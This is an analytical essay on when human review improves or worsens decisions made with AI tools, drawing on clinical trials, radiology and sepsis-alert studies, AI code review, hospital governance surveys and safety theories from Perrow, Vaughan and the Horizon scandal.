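Advice that is usually right could still help doctors overall, even if they follow it when it is wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people who are worse than the AI are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

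Those experiments used older systems, but one of the best-known early trials of a language model fits the pattern. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, researchers gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases in a trial published in 2024. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their reasoning, and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors with GPT-4 got almost no benefit from it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

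Later results are more mixed. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested 68 students on three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it. They also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone, so they were contributing something. But students have more to gain from help than experienced doctors do, and nobody had planted errors in the advice.

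Written cases also make the task easier, because whoever wrote the case has already asked the patient the right questions and left out most of the irrelevant answers. The largest of the recent trials used real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty, even a trial this large could easily miss a modest benefit. The trial found no sign that the model was harming patients.

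A hospital therefore cannot assume that adding a person to an AI system combines the strengths of both. In the three-centre clot study, radiologists with software made far fewer errors than either alone, but in the GPT-4 trial doctors failed to use most of the model's knowledge. The results may differ partly because the clot software marked a place on an image that a radiologist could examine, whereas checking GPT-4's diagnosis was often no easier than making one. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

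### Do explanations and training help?

Explanations have not reliably helped people reject bad advice from AI, although they should let a doctor, for example, check whether the reasons make sense. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no reliable difference to how well people and AI did together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

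The type of explanation an AI gives probably affects how well people judge its output. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which doctors reading chest X-rays saw either a local explanation, which highlighted the part of the image the AI had relied on, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. Dr Yi, one of the researchers, points out that local explanations take the doctor straight to the area of concern. This saves time if the area contains the disease, but wastes the doctor's attention on healthy lung if the disease is elsewhere.

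The evidence for training is weaker than its reputation suggests. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained and still followed bad advice, but they may have done even worse without training, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI training. However, a course could easily teach doctors to make better use of good advice without teaching them to reject bad advice.

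Training might do more if it resembled practice. The skilled bail judges apparently knew which facts were worth acting on, and Angelova and colleagues think that others could learn to concentrate on those facts. Radiologists could learn in a similar way if they regularly found out which of their overrides had been mistakes. If they only attended a lecture on automation bias, they would know that the problem existed but might not recognise it in themselves.

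### Losing the skill

A doctor who relies on software for long enough may become worse at the task it does for her. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies, all performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

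These doctors were experienced, so a fall of six percentage points within months is striking. But the researchers did not assign the software at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. It would take more studies of this kind, preferably randomised, to know how much skill doctors lose and how quickly.

Some loss of skill is harmless. Few people can do long division as well as their grandparents could, but they manage with calculators. Losing the skill of finding growths is more serious, because doctors need it when the software is unavailable and to notice when the software has missed one. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors is relying on a skill that using the software may weaken, and it can't detect any decline from the doctors' results with the software switched on.

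### Right nearly nine times in ten

The World Economic Forum's example of good human judgement comes from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, where radiologists were usually right when they overrode an AI tool. Researchers there examined 32,501 scans for clots in the lungs. The radiologists had seen the AI's output before they decided. When they disagreed with it, expert radiologists determined which was right.

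When the researchers presented the study at a conference in December 2024, they reported that the radiologists had been right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77%, according to Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. In the published version, the figure was 88.7%, according to RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists. Neither Carey nor RT explains the change, though both put the overall rate of disagreement at about 2.2%.

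The earlier figure combines two kinds of override that differ in accuracy. Radiologists were right about 85% of the time when they reported a clot that the AI had not flagged. When they rejected a clot that the AI had flagged, they were wrong 37% of the time, and so dismissed warnings of real clots in roughly 90 patients.

The larger problem is that the experts examined only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. If both missed a clot, or both saw one that wasn't there, the study counted their reading as correct. RT also reports that radiologists with the AI found 99.2% of clots, but this can only mean 99.2% of the clots that the radiologist or the AI noticed.

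A hospital deciding how far to rely on its radiologists would want to know what share of the AI's mistakes they caught. In the conference version, radiologists caught 545 mistakes. That would be 92% of the total if they accepted another 50, but only 52% if they accepted another 500. The published success rate would be the same in both cases. Experts could narrow this range by re-reading a random sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. If they checked 1,000 and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 100 of the remaining scans contained a mistake that both had made.

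In the 2023 batch analysis, radiologists read the scans without AI, and researchers ran the software afterwards. By the published counts, the two disagreed on 94 scans, and the software was right on 69 of them (73%). This study has the same weakness, since it also re-read only the disagreements. The products and hospitals may have differed, but the order of events could explain much of the reversal. Radiologists who see the AI's output first will accept most of its good suggestions, which then count as agreement. The remaining disagreements are cases where they feel sure enough to overrule the AI, so a high success rate there is weak evidence of how well they would do without it.

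Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found another reason to be careful with rates of agreement. They recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to view them. Radiologists who viewed about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the clots the AI flagged. Those who viewed 8% and those who viewed 45% both accepted 81%. Although these two groups agreed with the AI equally often, the 8% group may have been ignoring it and the 45% group scrutinising it.

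### When checking makes things worse

Suppose a reviewer checks every output of a system. She catches 40% of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 1% of the right ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, the error rate after her review is

0.6*e* + 0.01(1 − *e*).

The 0.6*e* is the errors she misses, and the rest is the errors she adds. For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| | System errs 5% of the time | System errs 0.5% of the time |
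|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 200 | 20 |
| Right outputs she spoils | 95 | about 100 |
| Wrong after review | 395 | about 130 |

Her review lowers the worse system's error rate from 5% to about 4%, but raises the better system's from 0.5% to about 1.3%. It makes no net difference when the system errs about 2.4% of the time. Her skill is the same in both columns. She is right 99% of the time when the system is right, but the better system produces 199 right outputs for every wrong one, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

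A catch rate of 40% is not pessimistic, since it lies within the range of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment when the suggestions were wrong. The figure of 1% may be generous. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* describes 1,052 X-ray examinations in which the AI was wrong 101 times and radiographers overrode it 204 times. At least 103 of the overrides must therefore have been of correct findings, which is about 11% of all the correct ones. Even if the radiographers caught every single mistake, they would have swapped 101 errors for 103. (This assumes that each override turned a yes into a no or the reverse. The AI had marked some findings as "doubtful", and overruling a doubt may not reverse anything.)

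The calculation rests on several assumptions, and a hospital should check whether they hold:

- **All errors cost the same.** If the better system's errors are all missed clots and the reviewer's are all false alarms, she prevents 20 missed clots at the price of about 100 false alarms. This is worth it if a missed clot is more than five times as bad as a false alarm, and it probably is.
- **Her decision is final.** If she could only refer doubtful cases to a colleague who always judged correctly, the colleague would look at about 120 cases and the better system's errors would fall to 30.
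- **She checks everything.** Suppose the 1,000 outputs about which the better system was least certain contained 40 of its 50 errors. If she checked only those, she would correct 16 and spoil about 10, so the total would fall to 44.
- **Her own rates stay the same.** A reviewer who hardly ever meets an error may stop looking, and then she will correct fewer than 40%. She may also overturn less, which would help.

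The example shows that a law or company policy requiring a person to review every output could make decisions less accurate, though it does not show that people should stop checking good systems. Finding out whether it does requires measuring both how often the reviewer catches the system's errors and how often she overrides correct outputs. A hospital could also use these two rates to decide which one to work on. With the better system, halving the reviewer's wrong overrides would remove about 50 errors, while doubling her catch rate to 80% would remove only 20.

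### More output than anyone can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where reviewers, unlike those discussed so far, increasingly lacked the time to do their job. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

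In data covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, monthly output per developer rose from about 21 pull requests to 44 in ten months. The number of developers also grew, so total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Many of the rest were approved without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and handled the extra work almost entirely by approving more of it without comment.

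These percentages understate the change, because there were about 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so by that measure the company's staff were reviewing more than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

It is less clear whether this did any damage. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and after a change written by AI, they were no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature. Perhaps many of the old reviews had been adding little. He and his colleagues are cautious, because these measures would miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. They think the results rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow decline. The company could not have detected either from its own target,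 which measured only the number of changes.

A heavier workload does not always make people's work worse. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 afterwards. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and patients' death rates hardly changed. However, ten scans a month is not many, and a radiologist still read each one.

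### Models that review models

The software company filled the gap with AI. The share of pull requests checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%, while AI also came to write about 90% of pull requests. Towards the end of the study, the company began to approve some automatically. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that academic publishing will also end up with AI writing papers and AI reviewing them, because one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. He proposes that reviewers largely ignore the prose, since good writing no longer shows that anyone did careful work.

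An AI reviewer is hard to classify as either judgement or a technical measure. It is an automated check on a system's output, but it also decides whether a particular change is sensible when no rule settles the answer, which people used to call judgement. Anyone who argues that trustworthy AI depends on judgement would have to say whether it matters that a person exercises it. It might matter if someone has to answer for the decision. For catching mistakes, though, AI and human reviewers should face the same test, which is how many wrong outputs they catch and how many right ones they spoil.

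Companies can run many copies of an AI reviewer cheaply, but the copies may all miss the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, while two AI reviewers did so 20.9% of the time. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. One AI reviewer and one human overlapped only 5.1% of the time, so a human panel would keep most of its variety if an AI replaced one member, but not if AIs replaced them all.

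A second reviewer who makes different mistakes from the first doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. If the system that errs 5% of the time gets a second reviewer with the same two rates, and either reviewer can overturn an output, the error rate stays at about 4% when the two always agree. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 64% of the wrong outputs between them but also overturn nearly 2% of the right ones, so the error rate falls only to about 3.7%. For the system that errs 0.5% of the time, adding the independent reviewer raises the error rate from 1.3% to about 2.2%, because giving every reviewer a veto increases false alarms as well as catches, whether the reviewers are people or models.

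A company can measure both rates by planting errors and seeing who notices. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary suitcases. A software company could plant known bugs among its pull requests, mix in changes that it has already checked thoroughly, and give the same set to its engineers and its AI reviewers. The planted bugs would have to resemble the ones the company fears, and a reviewer who did well on them could still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

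## What does an organisation add to individual skill and to tests?

Planting errors shows a company how many its reviewers miss, but somebody then has to act on the result. Many American hospitals had no such information about their sepsis alerts. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released software that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that hundreds of hospitals were using the software before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

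Even careful doctors and nurses could have overlooked the software's failures, because they saw one patient at a time and a patient whom the software had missed looked like any other patient without an alert. Only someone who compared thousands of hospital stays could see how badly the software was doing. An organisation can make that comparison and can also change the software or the way staff use it.

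### How a hospital corrects itself

Suppose a nurse notices that the hospital's software failed to flag a patient with sepsis. A single miss may be chance, so she needs to report it to someone who can compare it with other reports and with the records of patients nobody reported. If the software misses two cases in three, someone must have the authority to change the alert threshold or switch the software off, ideally without first having to persuade the executive who bought it. The nurse should also be told what happened, since people tend to stop filing reports when they never hear back.

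Many of these reports will concern near misses, in which the software failed but a doctor noticed in time. Near misses are easy to forget because nobody was harmed. If the software misses 100 sepsis patients a year and doctors catch 95 of them, a hospital that investigates only cases of harm will learn from five failures instead of 100. It may also misinterpret a fall in harm, which could be due to better software or just to more watchful doctors.

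All this takes time from other work. A doctor with four minutes per patient can't question many alerts, however well she understands the software. Local testing is a technical measure, and reading the results takes judgement, but the organisation still has to commission the tests and get the results to someone who can act on them.

### What an alarm is worth

Local testing matters even when the vendor's own test was honest. The monitor that looked for criminals among a million accounts flagged mostly innocent people because criminals were rare, and a medical tool has the same problem with a rare condition. Take a tool with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the patients who have a condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

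| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Alarms that are right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the share of alarms that are right is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

The vendor's test results don't include *p* for either hospital. Testers calculate sensitivity only from patients who have the condition and specificity only from those who don't, so neither figure depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. The same is true of the usual overall score, which is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A vendor who tested this tool on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients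 would find that 89% of its alarms were right, far more than either hospital would see.

*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* concerns software for detecting a heart disease. It assumes that 5% of patients have the disease, a realistic estimate for the researchers' own heart-failure patients, and cautions that the predictive values may not hold elsewhere. *Transforming sepsis management* advises judging a tool by its overall score and also by its sensitivity and share of correct alarms at the threshold staff will use.

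The difference soon affects staffing. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, staff at the first hospital spend about 21 minutes for each patient they find who needs help, and staff at the second spend 71. Staff at the second hospital will also notice that six alarms in seven are false, and may start to dismiss them all. This is the opposite of automation bias and just as dangerous for the 16 patients who need help.

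The second hospital could raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or have a nurse do a quick check before anyone calls a doctor. It could also use the tool only on patients with a fever. If 10% of them have sepsis, 47% of the alarms would be right, according to the first column of the table, but this assumes that the tool works equally well on feverish patients. It might not, because a fever makes patients without sepsis look more like those who have it, so the hospital would have to test the tool again on that group.

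### The same software in different hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold in each one to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

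| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Overall score | Alert threshold | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best overall score, but a smaller share of its alarms were right than at Emory or in Oregon, because it had so few sepsis patients. With Oregon's share of sepsis patients and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right. The thresholds differ even more. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and its staff could not have seen this from the alerts.

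The speed of the laboratory mattered too. In the first hour of a visit, the model's predictions are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result came back. These patients made up 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, the software caught about 42% of sepsis patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A faster laboratory might therefore have helped Michigan's patients without any change to the software.

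Wong and colleagues think much of the variation came from the patients, so these figures don't show that MetroHealth was better run than Michigan. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated cases, and the model seems better at detecting sepsis that begins before the patient reaches hospital. The study measured accuracy and was not designed to show whether fewer patients died. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which could make the alert appear correct, though the number of recorded cases did not change noticeably after the new model arrived.

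Results for the first version varied at least as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's overall score in independent studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients or visits and got an average of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Patel and colleagues estimate that chance accounts for almost none of the variation between sites, so even the independent average would be a poor guide to the model's performance in any one hospital.

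A randomised trial gives better evidence that the arrangements around an alert matter. At MetroHealth, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) set the first version of Epic's model to alert both emergency doctors and a pharmacist, who could speed up delivery of antibiotics. Among about 600 patients, those in the alert group typically received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3 hours in the other group. The same model had looked nearly useless elsewhere. But the trial did not compare the alert with and without the pharmacist, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the software and how much from the pharmacist.

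*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital in North Carolina used Sepsis Watch, a model built there. Specialist nurses watched the model's scores and phoned emergency doctors about worrying patients. The nurses had to work out when to call and how to raise the matter with a busy doctor who might not welcome it. Sepsis Watch has also had better reported test results than Epic's models, so comparing Duke with other hospitals would not separate the nurses' effect from the model's.

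An organisation can have the information it needs to correct a problem and still not act on it. Independent researchers reported in 2021 that Epic's first version performed poorly, and the second version did better in all four of the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Yet according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Some may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients, as it seems to have done at MetroHealth, while others may never have checked.

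### How many hospitals check

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest national figures on local testing in the United States. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records. Of those, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 71% had tested most or all of them, up from 63% a year earlier. 57% had tested most or all of their models for bias, and 58% monitored most or all of them after introducing them.

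Among hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 76% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. A year earlier the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap grew from 22 percentage points to 35. Money probably explains some of the gap. According to Healthcare Dive's report on a study of the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, as were those that had developed their own models.

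The survey probably makes testing look more thorough than it is. About half of the hospitals responded, and one person answered for each, usually the chief information officer. Nobody checked how good the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results. A group could answer yes after testing a model on all its hospitals together. Sepsis rates differed more than threefold between the systems Wong and colleagues studied, and if the hospitals within a group differ by a similar amount, a pooled test could hide a hospital where most alarms are false.

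In 15% of the hospitals, the respondent did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy. Respondents were supposed to be the people who knew most about their hospital's information technology, so a night-shift nurse would presumably have had even less idea whom to ask.

It is also unclear who would act on a bad result. Three-quarters of the hospitals said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. Several checkers can catch more errors than one, but each may assume another has done the work. A hospital with four accountable bodies still needs to specify which of them can switch off an alert, including at a weekend.

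Hospitals have since adopted AI faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The paper compares this with 32% in 2024, but the earlier figure counted only AI built into the record system. By that narrower measure, the share rose from 32% to 61% in a year. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that writes up a consultation from a recording. Such software is harder to test than a sepsis alert, because someone has to compare the note with what the doctor and patient said, and there is no single right note.

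### Responsible without the means to act

A hospital that lacks the staff to test its software can still write a policy saying that the doctor makes the final decision. The policy costs nothing and may move the blame for a mistake from the hospital to the doctor. Behn, Jungtäubl and colleagues (2026), in a chapter of the volume by Bücker and colleagues, call this responsibilisation, meaning that an organisation makes people responsible for something without giving them the resources or control to do it well.

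Their alternative is structural empowerment, a theory that the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter developed when she studied the unequal positions of men and women in a large company. Kanter looked at what people's jobs gave them access to. Behn and colleagues apply her four kinds of access to hospital staff who work with AI:

- Information about how the tool works, where its data came from and how the hospital makes decisions about it.
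- Resources, including training and enough working time to question an output.
- Support from colleagues, supervisors and developers, with clear rules about who is responsible for what.
- Opportunities to learn, and to take part in designing and introducing the tools.

They distinguish ability, which is a person's skill at a task, from capacity, which also includes the real freedom to use it. A radiologist who could spot the software's mistake but has 30 more scans to read before lunch has the ability but not the capacity. This distinction fits the capacity approach in the same volume. When skilled people keep missing errors, a manager can use it to check whether they are free to use their skill.

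Two invented doctors illustrate how the theory would apply. The first, Dr Anna Berger, is an experienced radiologist whose software flags a suspicious spot she might have missed. She examines it herself and decides that the patient needs further tests. She does not fully understand why small differences between patients change the software's output, but she can look at the image. She mainly needs the hospital to give her training, time, and support when she overrules the software.

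Dr Jonas Meier, an emergency doctor, uses a system that ranks patients by urgency and selects its own data from patient records, hospital statistics and even the news. He never knows which data it has used. The system might favour patients from wealthier neighbourhoods or those with fuller digital records. He could hardly detect this from the patients on one shift, but the hospital could by comparing months of rankings. Behn and colleagues conclude that individual staff will sometimes be unable to assess such systems at all, so the organisation should share out responsibility for assessing them.

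The scenarios illustrate the theory but do not test it. To show that Dr Berger's case is realistic, Behn and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped breast-screening programmes find more cancers without more false alarms. But that study measured the effect of the AI, so a hospital could learn little from it about the effect of giving radiologists more time or a say in choosing the tool. A hospital could test the effect of more time by giving staff on half of its wards protected time to question alerts, planting errors on all the wards, and comparing how many each group caught.

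There is some evidence that responsibilisation happens. In a footnote, Behn and colleagues mention first impressions from interviews in their own project, which suggest that organisations leave much of this work to employees. *The Wild West of Medicine* reports interviews with 22 people in the United States and Britain who had experience of governing AI in radiology. Hospitals differed widely in their expertise and in what their AI committees did, and some clinicians had taken on the work voluntarily. A doctor who checks software in her own time helps her hospital, but the checks will probably stop when she changes jobs.

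Behn and colleagues admit that empowerment is not a universal solution, partly because the technology may change faster than people can learn. They also see a danger in their own remedy, since making the use of AI more transparent can also make the staff's actions more visible. For example, a record of every alert that a doctor overruled could help her learn, but her manager could also use it to discipline her. If staff expect to be disciplined, they will overrule fewer alerts and report fewer problems.

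Few studies of trustworthy AI in organisations follow a deployment over time, look closely at its setting or consider how ready the organisation is. Vining, Karimian and colleagues (2025) identified this gap in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and organisational trust*, for which they examined 803 papers and drew on 54 that dealt with both trustworthy AI and its introduction in organisations. The team is partly based at ADAPT (2025), an Irish research centre, which reports that the review grew out of introducing AI for infection control in a hospital. They argue that organisations need to build trust, and repair it when it breaks, as well as meet a list of principles.

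*Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, starts from a similar complaint that researchers focus on technical attributes. Neither complaint proves that organisations matter more than software, since researchers can neglect a subject because it is unimportant. The sepsis studies, however, suggest that organisations do matter.

### Can good habits keep dangerous technology safe?

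People in other industries have argued about this for decades. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous technology with surprisingly few serious accidents. They included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets on a short, moving deck.

The researchers gave much of the credit to habits. Even the most junior sailor on deck is allowed and expected to halt flight operations if he sees a danger. When things get busy, officers defer to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. In a favourite story of this school, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor's superiors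 commended him at a ceremony.

Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, explained such habits as a kind of shared attention, in which people do their own jobs while keeping in mind how their work fits with everyone else's. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later advised organisations to treat small failures as symptoms of larger ones and to distrust simple explanations.

If this school is right, two hospitals with the same software and similar patients should get different results. The hospital where a nurse can suspend a faulty alert and is thanked for it should do better. That hospital also has to accept the disruption that false stops cause, as the carrier did when it diverted its planes.

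The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not say how many others had the same habits and had accidents anyway. Carriers also learn quickly from mistakes because a crashed jet is obvious, whereas a hospital can easily miss a patient whom the software failed to flag.

Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw (complexity) and trouble spreads before anyone can step in (tight coupling). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

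Perrow thought better habits could not remove this danger. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact in new ways. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to follow central orders exactly, and he doubted that an organisation could do both. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carrier crews do both. They follow strict procedures in routine work and let the experts take charge when trouble starts.

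Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than the optimists would have expected, and safety measures had contributed to some of them, but no weapon had gone off by accident. Both sides could therefore cite the record as support, which makes the dispute hard to settle even with decades of evidence.

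Perrow's theory predicts that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people connect systems. A tool that reorders a radiologist's queue is loosely coupled, because a person still reads every scan and has time to notice a mistake. A group of AI agents that act on one another's output within seconds is much more like the reactor, and agents of this kind were involved in one of the 2026 incidents at AI companies. Adding another AI to watch them might catch some errors and introduce others. Perrow would advise loosening the connections, for instance by adding delays or limiting what each agent can reach, and doing without the system if the connections can't be loosened and an accident would be bad enough.

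Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how an organisation can receive a warning through the proper channels and still make the wrong decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals on earlier flights. Each time, they investigated the damage, reported it and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement, and damage that would once have alarmed them became normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but they could not prove the danger to managers who had accepted seal damage for years.

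Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found that most of those involved had followed the rules, so NASA could not have prevented it just by telling people to obey them. In a hospital, it might begin when an update to the sepsis software raises the share of cases it misses from 40% to 45%. Nobody dies as a result, so the committee accepts the new figure and compares the next update with that. After a few updates the software could be missing 60% of cases, a rate the committee would never have accepted at the start.

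One defence is to write down, before anyone sees the results, how bad they must be for the hospital to switch the software off. The committee can still change the limit, but it will then have to explain why. An outsider who knows how well the software originally performed can also help, since people who have watched its performance slip gradually may not notice how much worse it has become.

After an accident, investigators can use the earlier warnings to choose between the theories. If a nurse knew about the fault and had nobody to tell, the hospital lacked the habits that the Berkeley researchers admired. If the committee discussed the fault three times and accepted it each time, Vaughan's account fits better. If nobody could have recognised the warning until the parts had failed together, it looks like one of Perrow's accidents, and a better reporting system would not have prevented it.

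## Where did the fault lie when trusted systems failed?

Investigators who have pieced together the warnings before an accident can also ask what would have stopped it. They imagine changing only one thing and ask whether the harm would still have happened or lasted as long. If a better test of the software would have prevented or shortened the harm, the accident is evidence for the importance of technical measures, whereas if a different decision would have done so with the same software, it is evidence for the importance of judgement and organisation.

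The method can't divide the blame when a failure has several causes. Suppose an office burns down because the heater was faulty, someone had stacked paper against it, and the smoke alarm had no battery. Changing any of these might have saved the building. The method is better at showing what to fix, since replacing a battery is easier than guaranteeing that a heater will never go wrong.

Two of the cases that follow, Britain's Horizon and Australia's Robodebt, did not involve modern AI, and neither system learned from data. Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt compared two sets of records and used simple division. They are still worth comparing with AI because an organisation can treat a computer's output as proof however the computer produced it. Public inquiries have also examined both more thoroughly than anyone has yet examined an AI incident. According to the Tasmanian Times'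 *Report* (2023), the Australian commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 government documents.

### Horizon: the computer's word against the postmaster's

From 1999 the Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Sub-postmasters run most of the branches as their own businesses. The Post Office generally made them repay any shortfall Horizon showed, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate.

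Like the monitor that flagged mostly innocent accounts, accounting software can be right about nearly every branch and still be poor evidence against one person. If it wrongly showed a serious shortfall in one branch in a thousand each year, a network of 12,000 branches would put 12 innocent people under suspicion annually. Juries that convicted on the shortfall alone would convict all of them.

English courts made this mistake easier by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could hardly do so, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. In December 2019 the High Court found that software faults had caused shortfalls many times.

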